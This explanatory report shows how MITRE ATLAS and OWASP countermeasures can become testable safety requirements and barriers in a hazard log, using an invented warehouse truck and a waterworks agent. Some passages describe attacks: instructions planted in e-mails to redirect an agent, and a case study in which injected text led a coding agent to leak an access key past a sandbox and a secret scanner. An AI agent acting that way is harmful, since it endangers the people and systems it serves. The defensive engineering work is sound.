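# Using MITRE ATLAS and OWASP mitigations as safety requirements and barriers

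## What are a hazard log, a safety requirement and a barrier?

MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists are public catalogues of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a collection of techniques for attacking systems that contain machine learning. OWASP, a foundation for software security, publishes lists of the most serious risks in particular kinds of software, including applications that use large language models. Both organisations pair the attacks with countermeasures, written as general advice.

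Safety engineers can use the MITRE ATLAS and OWASP catalogues to find out how an AI component might hurt somebody. The catalogues list countermeasures beside the attacks, and engineers can quickly copy these into a project's safety records. It is harder to decide whether a countermeasure belongs there, and under which heading. That depends on terms that come from fields such as railways, aviation and weapons, and that differ in places from those used in computer security.

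### Two invented systems and their hazards

Two invented systems serve as examples. One is a driverless truck that carries pallets around a warehouse where people also walk. The truck has a front camera and brakes when a machine-learned model detects a person in the camera's images. The hazard is that the truck fails to stop for a person the model missed.

The other is an agent at a waterworks, a language model with access to software tools. It reads operators' requests, maintenance notes and suppliers' e-mails, and it can change pump set points, which are the target pressures for the pumps' controllers. Its hazard is that it sets a pump outside the safe pressure range after reading hostile text, such as an instruction that an attacker has planted in an e-mail.

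A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm to people, property or the environment. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), the European Commission's rules for assessing risk on railways, defines it more briefly as "a condition that could lead to an accident". For the truck, the hazard is that it is moving with a person ahead of it and is not braking. The collision is the harm, and the model's failure to detect the person is a cause.

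It is useful to distinguish a hazard from its causes because one hazard usually has many. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, gives several reasons why a vision model errs, including dim light or fog, gaps in the training data, wrong labels, and a tendency to do worse on rare cases. Stickers designed to fool the model are another cause. The report concludes that such perception systems "will never be perfect", so the engineers who design the rest of the truck have to allow for misses.

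### One hazard through a log

A hazard log is the running record of each hazard, its causes, controls, evidence, remaining risk and status. ASEMS's *Hazard Log* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for military equipment projects, takes its definition from the standard Def Stan 00-056, which calls the log a "continually updated record of the Hazards, accident sequences and accidents" for a system. The ministry admits that some people find the name misleading, because the log also holds controls, risk evaluations and the reasons for accepting a risk. Railway engineers call it a hazard record. Engineers on Crossrail, the railway under central London, kept one for the whole project. Crossrail's *Project Wide Hazard Record Process* (2023) describes it as the central reference for tracing how engineers managed each hazard.

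*MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard practice for system safety, sets out the minimum contents of a hazard log: the hazards, the accidents they could cause, the risk assessments, the mitigation measures identified, the measures selected, the status, the verification that risk has fallen, and the formal acceptances of risk. Because identified and selected measures are separate items, a countermeasure from ATLAS or OWASP that nobody has yet assessed for the system at hand can be recorded as identified but not as selected. The Ministry of Defence similarly says that reports drawn from the log should separate controls already in place from those a project is only considering or planning.

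The truck's hazard might look like this in a log:

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Cause | The camera model misses a person: dim light, unusual posture, a printed pattern that defeats the detector |
| Hazard | The truck is moving towards a person and is not braking |
| Harm | Crushing injury or death |
| Initial risk | Catastrophic, Occasional: High |
| Safety requirement | The truck shall stop at least half a metre short of any person in its path, at every permitted speed and load, whether or not the camera model has detected the person |
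| Control | A laser scanner, separate from the camera, that applies the brakes when anything enters the stopping distance |
| Verification evidence | Braking tests with a dummy at each speed and load: incomplete |
| Residual risk | Catastrophic, Improbable: Medium (a target until the test results arrive) |
| Owner | Truck manufacturer for the scanner; warehouse operator for keeping it clean |
| Status | Open |

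The risk entries use the Department of Defense's scales, which combine how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. A death is rated Catastrophic. If such an accident is likely to happen sometime in the truck's life, its probability is Occasional and the risk is High. The scanner doesn't make a collision less deadly, so it can lower only the probability. At Remote the risk becomes Serious, and at Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million, it becomes Medium. Medium is the lowest rating for a Catastrophic hazard that hasn't been eliminated.

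Other fields use different grids with much the same property. In the hazard log for UK Core, a set of British health-data specifications, a catastrophic consequence with very low likelihood still scores 3 out of 5. That log follows the NHS standards for clinical risk, including DCB0129, which applies to organisations that build health software. The standards may change soon. NHS England advertised a consultation to manufacturers and users in *Clinical Risk Management*, and it closed on 11 September 2026. According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), the reviewers want to take account of AI.

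"Occasional" is an unreliable entry when the cause lies in software. The Department of Defense says that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine, and that historical data cannot supply it. Its engineers therefore grade software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware, and use that grade and the hazard's severity to set how much checking the software needs. A camera model that alone decides whether the truck brakes would fall in the most demanding grade, autonomous. If a scanner could step in independently and in time, the model would plausibly drop to semi-autonomous. For a Catastrophic hazard, however, adding one scanner, however good, would not reduce the checking the model needs, because both grades require analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing.

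The owner field in a hazard log needs care because, according to the Ministry of Defence, a hazard usually has no single owner. Several kinds of control apply to it, so the Ministry tells projects to assign each one to someone: a design change to the main contractor, a course topic to a training authority, and an operating procedure to the user. The European Commission requires the record to name who is in charge of controlling each hazard. If one organisation cannot control a hazard alone, it must bring in another, and the hazard counts as controlled only after the other has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution. The firm that sells the waterworks its agent is in this position because it cannot fit a relief valve to the waterworks' pipe. Sharma's chapter on railway practice, *Hazard Log Structure*, describes the transfer of hazards between logs as a crucial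 issue on every project.

The ministry advises keeping a hazard's status open until someone has confirmed that every mitigation action is satisfactorily complete. ASEMS's *Hazard Log*, a shorter guide with the same title, suggests an intermediate status for hazards awaiting that confirmation. When a hazard no longer matters, engineers close it and record why, rather than deleting it. Closure is the decision that a hazard needs no further risk reduction, and it has its own rules.

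### Four things that people call mitigation

The Department of Defense defines a mitigation measure as an action required to eliminate a hazard or reduce its risk. This definition is broad enough to cover a line of advice, a clause in a specification and a steel valve. Four narrower terms distinguish between such measures better, as the waterworks example shows.

A **mitigation entry** is a countermeasure as a catalogue describes it, before anyone has adapted it to a system. For example, an entry might advise developers to give an agent only the permissions it needs. This advice is sound, but it doesn't mention any pump or pressure, or explain how an inspector could check whether anyone has followed it.

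A **safety requirement** is a statement of what the system must do or must never do to keep a hazard's risk acceptable, with a criterion for checking it. One requirement for the agent is that no command shall move a pump's set point below 3 bar or above 6 bar. The criterion is that the controller must reject every value outside that range in an agreed set of tests.

A **control** is what people build, configure or do. Here it could be a fixed limit inside the pump controller, where the agent cannot change it.

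A **barrier** is a control that can by itself stop a given cause from leading to harm, or limit the harm. The fixed limit looks like a candidate. A weekly review of the agent's commands is a useful control but not a barrier, because the pipe may burst before anyone reads them.

Under the European railway rules, risk assessment identifies possible safety measures, and those that the assessors select to control the risk become safety requirements. Someone must then demonstrate that the system complies with them. The National Academies likewise list developing mitigations, specifying safety requirements, designing the system and verifying it as separate steps. Copying a catalogue entry into a hazard log's control field skips most of these steps.

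"Barrier" has the least settled meaning of the four words. *Bow Tie Methodology*, from Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA), uses it as another name for a control. The European Commission defines a barrier as a technical, operational or organisational measure outside the system under assessment. By that definition, the fixed limit is a barrier if engineers are assessing only the agent, but not if they are assessing the whole waterworks, because the limit is then part of the system.

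Under the railway rules, calling a control a barrier can change the safety target for a technical function. If the function's failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the developer need not reduce the risk further after demonstrating at most one failure in a billion operating hours. The rules add conditions about design faults and safe integration. If the failure does not lead directly to the accident, the developer may work to a less demanding target by demonstrating that barriers achieve the same level of safety. The conditions for crediting a control as a barrier are strict because a wrong credit can weaken the demands on the function the control was supposed to back up.

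### The order of preference among controls

Safety engineers do not treat all controls as equals. The Department of Defense ranks them in five steps, in decreasing order of effectiveness, and an engineer moves down the list only when the step above is infeasible or inadequate. For the truck the steps might run as follows:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design: trucks and people never share a floor.
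2. Alter the design to reduce severity or probability: a lighter truck with a lower top speed.
3. Add engineered features or devices: the laser scanner that applies the brakes.
4. Provide warnings: a horn and a flashing lamp.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment: floor markings, a safety course, bright vests.

The department says projects should avoid relying on the fifth step alone for hazards in the two worst severity classes. It adds that training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard into the Eliminated row of the risk table. The department amended the standard in *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), and the US Air Force applies the amended standard's order of precedence in *DAFI 91-202 AFMCSUP AEDCSUP*.

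It is easy to claim too early that a hazard has been eliminated. Suppose the waterworks no longer lets the agent change set points, only recommend them. Hostile text then can't affect the pump directly. But an operator may still follow a bad recommendation, so the hazard remains, with a person now between the cause and the harm.

### The bow-tie

A bow-tie diagram shows where on that path each control acts. *Creating BowTies*, a guide from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, places a "top event" at the centre of the diagram, which is something undesirable from which recovery is still possible. Causes, which the guide calls threats, are on the left, and consequences are on the right. Barriers sit on the lines connecting them to the top event, with prevention barriers on the left and recovery barriers on the right.

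The word "hazard" has a slightly different meaning here. In MAA's *Bow tie methodology*, a set of examples from British military aviation, the hazard is two or more aircraft flying near each other in uncontrolled airspace, which is routine, and the top event is the loss of safe separation. A hazard in the sense of a dangerous state, such as the truck heading toward someone, is closer to the top event.

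For the waterworks, the knot is a pump set outside its safe range. The left side shows three causes: the agent obeys hostile text in an e-mail, the agent mistakes pounds per square inch for bar, or an operator asks for the wrong pressure. A filter that looks for hidden instructions in incoming mail sits only on the first cause's line. The fixed limit in the controller sits close to the knot, across all three lines. The right side shows the consequences: excess pressure can burst a main beside a work crew, and low pressure can let dirty groundwater seep into the pipes. A relief valve protects the crew but doesn't keep out groundwater, so the waterworks might also keep a standby pump that starts when pressure falls.

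The CAA's companion page, *Bowtie elements*, adds the steps of marking any condition that affects how well a control performs and adding measures against it. For example, a technician might widen the pressure limit during maintenance and forget to restore it. The measure against this would be a check before the pump returns to service.

### How a security countermeasure differs

The mail filter and the fixed limit also show how security and safety differ in purpose. A security countermeasure protects an asset, such as a model, a data set or a service, against an attacker, while a safety requirement limits harm whatever the cause. Even if the filter works perfectly, a unit error can still send the pump to a dangerous pressure. The fixed limit holds whether the command results from an attack or a unit error, and it works without anyone having to identify the cause.

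Some security aims are only loosely related to harm. Stopping a thief from copying the truck's camera model protects the manufacturer's investment and may hinder an attacker who wants to practise on a copy, but it does not protect a person standing in a badly lit aisle.

Safety standards can have the opposite gap. The scope statement of EN 50126-2, a European railway safety standard, explicitly excludes requirements for system security (SIST, 2018). The Department of Defense defines an accident by its "unintentional" harm, which does not easily cover someone planting a hostile e-mail on purpose. The National Academies warn that connections between safety-critical systems bring new safety risks from adversarial attacks, and that machine-learned components will need new defences. The catalogues help by supplying causes that a team used to worn brakes and fog may not think of. In the truck's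 log, the printed pattern goes into the cause field next to dim light. The safety requirement can stay the same because it already applies whether or not the model has detected the person.

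## What do ATLAS and OWASP mitigation entries say, and what do they leave out?

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a data file, so anyone can check what the catalogue records about a countermeasure. Release 2026.07 of MITRE ATLAS (2026) contains 37 mitigation entries, numbered AML.M0000 to AML.M0036. There were 26 in September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025).

Existing entries change too. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the catalogue has moved to monthly releases. On 31 July 2026 the editors revised 17 mitigation entries and added one. A hazard log that cites a mitigation by number should therefore also name the release.

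### The fields of an entry

M0026 is one of the entries that fit the waterworks agent. Its record looks like this, with the description shortened:

| Field | Content of M0026 |
|---|---|
| Name | Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration |
| Description | Control the permissions of agents that have more privileges than a normal user, and grant only those needed for the agent's designated tasks |
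| References | None |
| Dates | Created 29 October 2025, modified 23 December 2025 |
| Lifecycle phase | Deployment |
| Category | Technical - Cyber |

Each record also has identifiers, and four entries point to a counterpart in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Only five of the 37 entries have references, and most of these references are to guides, product documentation, open-source tools or papers on training methods. The dates help with tracing but aren't fully reliable. For example, M0022, on aligning generative models, has a last-modified date of July 2025 but cites papers from May and June 2026.

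The lifecycle field lists one or more of six phases, from business and data understanding to monitoring and maintenance. The category is Policy, Technical - AI or Technical - Cyber, and one entry has all three. These categories don't correspond to anything in a hazard log. For example, using several physical sensors (M0009) is Technical - Cyber, while having a person approve an agent's actions (M0029) is Technical - AI.

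No field records how well a mitigation works, which attackers it can withstand, how to test it or what risk remains afterwards. Suppose the waterworks does everything M0026 recommends. The agent loses access to billing records, which it doesn't need, but keeps permission to change pump set points because that is its job. An attacker can still exploit that permission through a hostile e-mail, so the hazard remains.

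An attacker who can only send e-mails has to work within the agent's permissions, but one with a stolen administrator account can widen them. M0026 applies to both cases without distinguishing between them.

MITRE does grade the evidence behind the use of attack techniques, and the ATLAS data has included this "maturity" grade since September 2025. A technique is "Feasible" if researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting. The next grade up is "Demonstrated", for techniques shown to work in more realistic exercises, and "Realized" is for those that attackers have used in real incidents. For instance, publishing poisoned datasets is graded Demonstrated and publishing poisoned models is graded Realized. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter that lets users separate mature threats from emerging ones.

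Attacks have a grade that shows whether they have ever worked outside a laboratory, but mitigations do not.

### The "mitigates" link

A link called "mitigates" connects each mitigation to the techniques it is supposed to counter. The release has 338 of these links, each with a short note. This is the only type of link, so it covers prevention, detection, training and testing.

In technique AML.T0053, for example, an attacker gets an agent to use its tools for the attacker's own purposes, as the hostile e-mail does at the waterworks. The data links twelve mitigations to this technique but does not rank them. They are guardrails, guidelines, model alignment, telemetry logging, three kinds of permission settings, human approval, limits on tool use when untrusted text is present, segmentation, input and output validation, and red teaming.

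The notes describe very different measures. Segmentation (M0032) includes sandboxing, or running code in an isolated environment with limited access to the network and other resources. According to its note, segmentation can prevent attackers from using an agent's tools for unsafe actions that affect other components. An engineer can test this claim about prevention by building the boundary and trying to get through it.

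The note for telemetry logging (M0024) reads: "Log AI agent tool invocations to detect malicious calls." Like the weekly review of the agent's commands, a log has no effect on the pump until a person or another device acts on it. The entry has no field for who reads the log or how quickly.

Guidelines (M0021) are instructions to the model, for instance in its system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before users' requests. For five of the eight techniques linked to M0021, MITRE ATLAS says that guidelines "can instruct the model to refuse a response to unsafe inputs". That would be true even if the instruction never worked.

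User training (M0018) links to techniques such as phishing and tricking people into running malicious files, but not to T0053. According to one of its notes, training "will make" users "less susceptible", whereas sandboxing only "can prevent" unsafe actions. The Department of Defense's order of preference would rank sandboxing above training, which is on the lowest step, so the confidence of a note's wording is a poor guide to the strength of the measure.

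Some notes only restate the threat and don't describe a defence. M0017 recommends serving models from the cloud instead of installing them on devices, and one of its notes is "With full access to the model, an adversary could perform white-box attacks." White-box attacks are designed with knowledge of the model's internals. A second note for M0017, one for M0001 and two for M0019 also describe only the threat. For the truck, M0017 would also make emergency braking depend on a wireless connection.

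ATLAS links few mitigations to the harms that matter most to a safety engineer. It has a family of techniques for harms outside the attacked system, including financial loss, harm to users and theft of intellectual property, but only theft of intellectual property has any mitigations linked to it. The description of guardrails (M0020) calls them "safety controls", but most of its examples concern matters such as offensive content, leaked personal data and unsupported claims. An engineer searching the catalogue for "safety" should therefore check which sense of the word applies.

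The structured data for case studies of past attacks doesn't fill the gap, because it doesn't record which defences the victims had or whether those defences worked. Each case study is a sequence of steps, and an "employs" link connects every step to a technique, but no link connects a case study to a mitigation. Readers can get information about the defences only from the prose.

In one case study, researchers attacked Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in response to events on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The agent's shell commands could run in a sandbox with credentials removed from their environment, but its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox. The researchers planted text that presented their request as a compliance review, and the agent used the file-reading tool to obtain an access key. It then printed the key without its usual prefix, so GitHub's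 scanner for leaked secrets didn't recognise it. A log entry could have accurately recorded that sandboxing was in place, even though the sandbox would not have prevented this attack.

Counting mitigations can also mislead because the entries overlap. Suppose the waterworks adds a dialog in which an operator must approve every set-point change. That dialog implements M0029 on human approval, the part of M0020 that recommends approval for high-impact actions, and the advice in M0030 to consider always requiring confirmation for such actions. A hazard log organised by catalogue number would show three mitigations, although the waterworks has built only one control.

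### Thirty-seven entries in five kinds

Sorting the entries by what an engineer would have to demonstrate is more useful for safety work. The classification below and the counts of links are this report's own.

| Kind | Mitigation entries | Links | What an engineer would have to demonstrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design constraint | M0002 Output Obfuscation; M0004 Query Limits; M0005 Access Control at Rest; M0009 Multi-Sensor Fusion; M0011 Restrict Library Loading; M0012 Encryption; M0013 Code Signing; M0014 Verify AI Artifacts; M0017 Model Distribution; M0019 Access Control in Production; M0026 Privileged Agent Permissions; M0027 Single-User Agent Permissions; M0028 Agent Tool Permissions; M0029 Human In-the-Loop; M0030 Restrict Tools on Untrusted Data; M0031 Memory Hardening; M0032 Segmentation; M0033 Input and Output Validation; M0036 Resource Limits | 143 | The limit exists, covers every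 route to the hazard and stays in force |
| Performance claim about a learned component | M0003 Model Hardening; M0006 Ensembles; M0010 Input Restoration; M0020 Guardrails; M0021 Guidelines; M0022 Model Alignment | 67 | How often the component gives the right answer, and under which attacks |
| Detection | M0007 Sanitize Training Data; M0015 Adversarial Input Detection; M0016 Vulnerability Scanning; M0024 Telemetry Logging; M0034 Deepfake Detection | 46 | How much it misses, and whether a response follows in time |
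| Organisational measure | M0000 Limit Public Information; M0001 Limit Model Release; M0018 User Training; M0023 AI Bill of Materials; M0025 Dataset Provenance | 39 | People do it, and keep doing it |
| Verification activity | M0008 Validate AI Model; M0035 AI Red Team | 43 | The tests represent the hazard, and someone acts on the results |

Roughly half of the entries are design constraints, which an engineer can usually inspect or test without first trusting the AI model. For example, an engineer can check whether a permission list includes the pump controller. That check doesn't establish whether the constraint matters for a particular hazard.

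A performance claim is harder to use. According to one ATLAS note, hardened models "are more robust to adversarial inputs", meaning inputs crafted to make a model err. The truck's manufacturer would need to know how much more robust its camera model is, against which printed patterns, and whether it still detects people in dim light. The answers depend on the model and its training data, so a general catalogue could not provide them.

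Several entries could go in either group. Guardrails (M0020), for example, can be fixed rules, such as a list of permitted values, or learned classifiers and language models that assess a request. A rule that rejects any set point above 6 bar is a design constraint, while a language model that checks whether a set point looks reasonable involves a performance claim. The table puts M0020 in the second group because its description covers both kinds, and a learned guardrail shouldn't receive the same credit as a fixed rule.

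Human approval has a similar problem. Software can reliably hold a command until an operator clicks a button, but the operator might approve a bad pressure setting at the end of a long shift. MITRE ATLAS suggests more oversight for tasks with more serious consequences, with several approvers for the most serious, but it doesn't estimate how often approvers catch mistakes.

M0009 describes a weaker safeguard than the truck's laser scanner, which applies the brakes itself whatever the camera model predicts. The entry recommends several independent sensors, ideally of different types, so that tampering with one doesn't overly influence the model's predictions, but a learned model may still make the final decision. A manufacturer could follow M0009 by feeding both the camera and the scanner into one model, and the scanner would then no longer brake independently of the model.

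The names of entries can also mislead. "Verify AI Artifacts" (M0014) is about checksums, short codes that change when someone alters a file. A correct checksum shows that the truck is running the file its manufacturer intended, but the model in that file may still detect people poorly. Code signing (M0013) has a similar limit. Its notes describe a "guarantee" that nobody has manipulated a model since signing, but if an attacker poisoned the model before then, the signature will still be valid.

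### Why red teaming and validation are not barriers

The AI Red Team entry (M0035), which MITRE ATLAS added on 21 July 2026, has 33 links, more than any other mitigation. A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. This work is valuable, but it may have ended months before the truck meets someone wearing an odd pattern. The exercise can protect that person only through changes that engineers made after it.

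The notes for M0035 usually recommend testing and then making changes based on the results. The note on evading models, for example, recommends carrying out digital and physical attacks, then using the successful ones to improve the model, the detection of hostile inputs, human oversight and monitoring. Only these improvements reduce risk. If the team finds a pattern that hides a person and nobody changes anything, the truck is as dangerous as before, though its manufacturer now knows about the problem. If the team finds nothing, the risk is also unchanged, but there may be better grounds for believing it is low.

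Validate AI Model (M0008) is similar. It covers tests for hidden triggers, data leakage and hostile influence, and several notes say only that such tests increase confidence that nobody has manipulated the model. Another note overstates this by suggesting that validation can "ensure" the model performs as intended. M0008 also covers monitoring for gradual changes in a model or its data, which is detection rather than verification. In the hazard log, test results belong under verification evidence, and any changes engineers make in response belong under controls.

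The distinction matters in practice because red teaming is the only mitigation linked to four of the listed techniques and sub-techniques. In one of these, an attacker changes an agent's configuration, including its instructions, tools, security settings or approval requirements. At the waterworks, the attacker might switch off the operator's approval dialog this way. If an engineer copied "red teaming" into the control field, the log would appear to contain a control for this cause when it contained only a plan for testing.

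M0035 supplies some of what other entries lack. It recommends defining the attacker's objectives, access, knowledge and resources, setting success criteria before testing, and measuring effects on the whole system as well as on the AI component. It also includes safety among the properties to examine and recommends retesting after repairs. A team could use this plan to test many of the other 36 entries, but would have to set its own pass mark. For the waterworks, the pass mark might be that no hostile message moves a pump outside 3 to 6 bar.

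### Entries that state their limits

Some of the best sentences in the catalogue explain when a mitigation won't work. For example, M0004 recommends limiting how many requests a user can send to an AI service, since many attacks need repeated attempts. Its description warns that limits may not protect against attacks that need few requests or run on an offline model.

In another case study, a red team attacked a commercial face-identification service, first querying it to learn which people it could identify. The team then trained a substitute model on public data and used it to design a visual pattern. It printed the pattern, placed it in the physical environment and made the real system misidentify its target. A limit on requests could have slowed the first queries but not the work on the substitute. Someone could design a pattern to fool the truck's camera model in the same way, without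 ever sending the manufacturer a request.

M0010 covers cleaning up a model's inputs, for example by compressing an image to disrupt a hostile pattern. Unlike most entries, it recommends testing against a specific kind of attacker, an adaptive one who knows about the clean-up step and designs around it. It gives no test procedure or pass mark.

Other entries contain conditions that an engineer can check:

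- M0022 warns that fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, can remove a model's earlier alignment. A team that fine-tunes the waterworks agent would need to repeat its safety tests.
- M0033 recommends checking an agent's inputs and outputs outside the agent itself. Asking the agent to check its own set points would not satisfy this.
- M0031, on protecting an agent's stored memory, specifies that content filters do not replace access control or the ability to restore an earlier version.

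These cautions appear in free text, and a short spreadsheet note can easily omit them. For instance, the note linking M0004 to slowing the creation of hostile inputs doesn't mention offline models, so an engineer who reads only the notes will miss that warning.

### OWASP's lists

On 3 August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications, with updated rankings and more threats covered. The list ranks risks and gives mitigations as advice under each one, along with explanations and examples of attacks. OWASP credits hundreds of AI security experts with the work.

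OWASP also mentions new research based on thousands of real AI security incidents. It does not claim that the incidents measure how well the mitigations work, and a collection of incidents would be weak evidence for that because it does not show what share of all comparable applications use each mitigation. Suppose 300 of 1,000 attacked applications had an input filter. If 60 per cent of all comparable applications use one, the filter may have helped, because filtered applications are under-represented among the victims. If only 30 per cent use one, there is no sign of a benefit. Incident data is much better suited to identifying which attacks happen and deciding which deserve attention.

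The 2025 edition's entry on Excessive Agency is a good example of OWASP's advice. It covers damaging actions that a system takes in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused the model to malfunction. This makes it suitable for safety work, since it covers the agent's unit errors as well as hostile e-mails. OWASP identifies three root causes: tools that can do more than the task requires, permissions that are too broad, and too much freedom to act without a check.

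To address those causes, OWASP recommends that developers remove unnecessary tools, narrow the remaining ones, and avoid open-ended tools, such as one that can run any command. Tools should act with the user's own permissions, and a person should approve high-impact actions. OWASP also advises that the system receiving a request should decide whether to allow it, instead of relying on the model's judgement. The pump controller's fixed limit applies the same idea to a physical quantity.

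The 2025 OWASP text separates logging and rate limiting from the other measures because they can limit the damage but don't prevent the problem. MITRE ATLAS, with its single "mitigates" link, doesn't make this distinction. The OWASP entry includes an example of an attack by e-mail on a mail assistant but, like the MITRE entries, gives no measured effectiveness, pass criterion or statement of the remaining risk.

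OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications recommends "least agency", meaning that an agent gets no more autonomy than its task needs. OWASP's AI Exchange, a larger guide organised by threat, has a group of controls for limiting the effects of unwanted model behaviour, including human oversight and minimal privileges for the model. This group is closest to how a safety engineer thinks, because it is based on the assumption that the model will sometimes behave badly.

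Agreement between MITRE ATLAS and OWASP can't be assumed to be independent confirmation, because each refers to the other's work. OWASP maps its 2026 risks to ATLAS, and ATLAS cites OWASP material in its entries on guardrails, memory, red teaming and resource limits. The entry on resource limits, dated 31 July 2026, cites OWASP's 2025 edition, which the 2026 edition replaced three days later. If a hazard log lists the same countermeasure under both catalogues, it cites the same advice twice and still lacks a test result.

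## How is a mitigation entry turned into a safety requirement?

A safety requirement needs a quantity, a limit and a test. For the truck, these depend on how fast it moves, how well it brakes and who might be standing in front of it. MITRE's ATLAS fact sheet describes mitigations as "security concepts and classes of technologies" that can stop an attack from succeeding. A safety engineer wants to prevent an injury, so it is better to start from the injury and work back to the mitigation entry.

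### From the hazard to the entry

For the truck, the work could go in this order:

1. Write down the hazard and the path that leads to it. A person stands in the aisle, the camera takes an image, the model finds nobody in it, the controller has no reason to brake, and the truck keeps moving.
2. Find where the attack technique enters that path. A printed pattern enters through the image and takes effect in the model's output.
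3. State what must stay true for nobody to get hurt, without naming any defence. The truck must come to rest at least half a metre short of the person.
4. Look for catalogue entries that could help to keep this true.
5. Write the requirement.
6. Allocate it to a component or a person.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. An engineer who opens the catalogue first and picks model hardening will probably write a requirement like "The camera model shall resist adversarial inputs". The manufacturer could claim to have met that after one round of retraining on altered images, whether or not the truck stops for people.

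A usable requirement has five parts. The subject is the component or person that must act. The measurable condition is a quantity and its limit, such as a distance or a rate of missed detections. The operating limits are the speeds, loads and light levels at which the requirement applies. The attacker assumptions cover what the attacker knows, owns and can touch, and are needed because hardly any defence holds against someone with unlimited access. The pass criterion is the test result that counts as success. "The camera model shall resist adversarial inputs" can't be tested because it has only a subject and a vague mention of an attack.

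### How early the truck must react

The truck's measurable condition comes from its stopping distance. It travels at 2 m/s, slows at 2 m/s² and takes 0.3 seconds to react, which includes taking a measurement, processing it and applying the brakes. With speed *v*, reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 2 × 0.3 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 m

If the truck first senses a person standing less than 1.6 m away, it will hit them even if everything else works. The hazard log requires half a metre of clearance, so the latest acceptable detection point is 2.1 m away.

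A person may also be walking towards the truck. The truck needs 1.3 seconds to stop, and someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers 1.95 m in that time, so the detection point moves out again, to about 4.1 m. A heavy load that halved the deceleration would move it to about 6.6 m. The requirement should therefore state the operating limits, because 4.1 m is correct only if the truck can slow at 2 m/s².

### Multi-sensor fusion becomes a braking rule

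Entry M0009 in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) recommends independent sensors and says to "corroborate observations across sensors". For the truck, somebody has to turn "corroborate" into a rule for what happens when the camera and the laser scanner disagree, and the word allows two opposite rules. If the truck brakes only when both sensors report something, an attacker with a printed pattern has to fool only the camera, and the scanner's correct report counts for nothing. If the truck brakes when either sensor reports something, the scanner can still save the person. So the requirement might read:

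> If the camera model detects a person, or the laser scanner detects anything, within 4.1 m in the truck's path, the truck shall brake to a stop, whatever the other sensor reports. The truck shall reach full braking within 0.3 seconds of the measurement.

The words "anything at all" are included because labels go wrong even without an attacker. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes an indoor test in which a panel printed with the back of a car was placed in front of a self-driving golf cart. The cart's object detector often labelled the whole panel a bed.

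In the same tests, the cart sometimes misclassified an object at a fixed, safe distance as too close, and a single brake signal committed it to a complete stop. The team proposed making the cart react only after several brake signals in a row. If the truck used this fix and its scanner measured ten times a second, waiting for a third signal would add 0.2 seconds. In that time the truck travels 0.4 m and a walking person 0.3 m, so the 4.1 m would have to increase to about 4.8 m.

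Majority voting is a common way to settle disagreements between sensors, but it needs at least three. The cart measured distance with only two, a laser scanner and a stereo camera, so the team trusted the scanner more and used the camera as a check. They also found that the scanner could miss an obstacle in the camera's blind spot, or misjudge its distance. The truck's requirement should therefore state which area each sensor covers.

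### Model hardening becomes a limit on missed detections

M0003 recommends designing and training a model to keep its intended performance on inputs that an attacker has altered, including physical inputs. To turn this into a safety requirement, the manufacturer has to specify which alterations the model must handle and how many misses are acceptable.

The requirement also has to define a miss. Suppose the camera model overlooks a person in 7 per cent of single frames. If those misses were unrelated, it would overlook the same person in three consecutive frames only about once in 2,900 attempts. But a printed pattern that hides someone in one frame will probably hide them in the next, since the pattern hasn't changed. A limit on misses per approach doesn't depend on misses being unrelated. Each time the truck drives towards a person, it counts as a miss if the model hasn't detected them by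 the time the gap has shrunk to 4.1 m.

The assumed attacker needs as much thought as the number. The requirement assumes an attacker who has a copy of the camera model and can test patterns on it without limit. MITRE records a case in which researchers from the firm Skyld extracted models from the Google Photos app for Android. Where the files were encrypted, the researchers intercepted them after the app had decrypted them to run. Somebody who buys a truck could try the same with its camera model.

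Finally, the requirement has to apply to each version of the model separately. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that classifies network sessions as clean or attacks, and its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent. However, it misclassified 784 sessions that it had classified correctly before retraining. A retrained model that detects people in camera images could likewise score better on average but miss someone the old version detected.

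### User training gives only a procedure

M0018 recommends teaching developers about risks in the AI supply chain and teaching users to recognise deepfakes and phishing, but neither group is in the aisle with the truck. The nearest measure for the truck is a rule that warehouse staff report unfamiliar patterns on clothing, pallets or walls, though this goes beyond what the entry says.

The rule may be worth having, but it doesn't change how the truck behaves. Staff can't tell by looking whether a pattern defeats the camera model. A worker who recognises the danger as the truck approaches has a second or two to get out of the way. The log should list the rule as a procedure owned by the warehouse operator, and the requirements on the truck should be as strict as they would be without it.

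The three results look like this side by side. The figures are invented, apart from those that follow from the stopping distance.

| Part | From M0009 | From M0003 | From M0018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Braking controller | Camera model | Warehouse staff |
| Measurable condition | Brakes if either sensor detects something within 4.1 m; full braking within 0.3 s | Misses the person in no more than 1 in 100 approaches | Report unfamiliar patterns before the end of the shift |
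| Operating limits | Up to 2 m/s; deceleration of at least 2 m/s²; people walking at up to 1.5 m/s | 50 to 1,000 lux; person standing, bending or crouching; pattern up to 40 by 40 cm | Every shift, including temporary staff |
| Assumed attacker | Can fool either sensor, but not both at once | Owns a copy of the model; cannot touch the truck | Leaves patterns where staff can see them |
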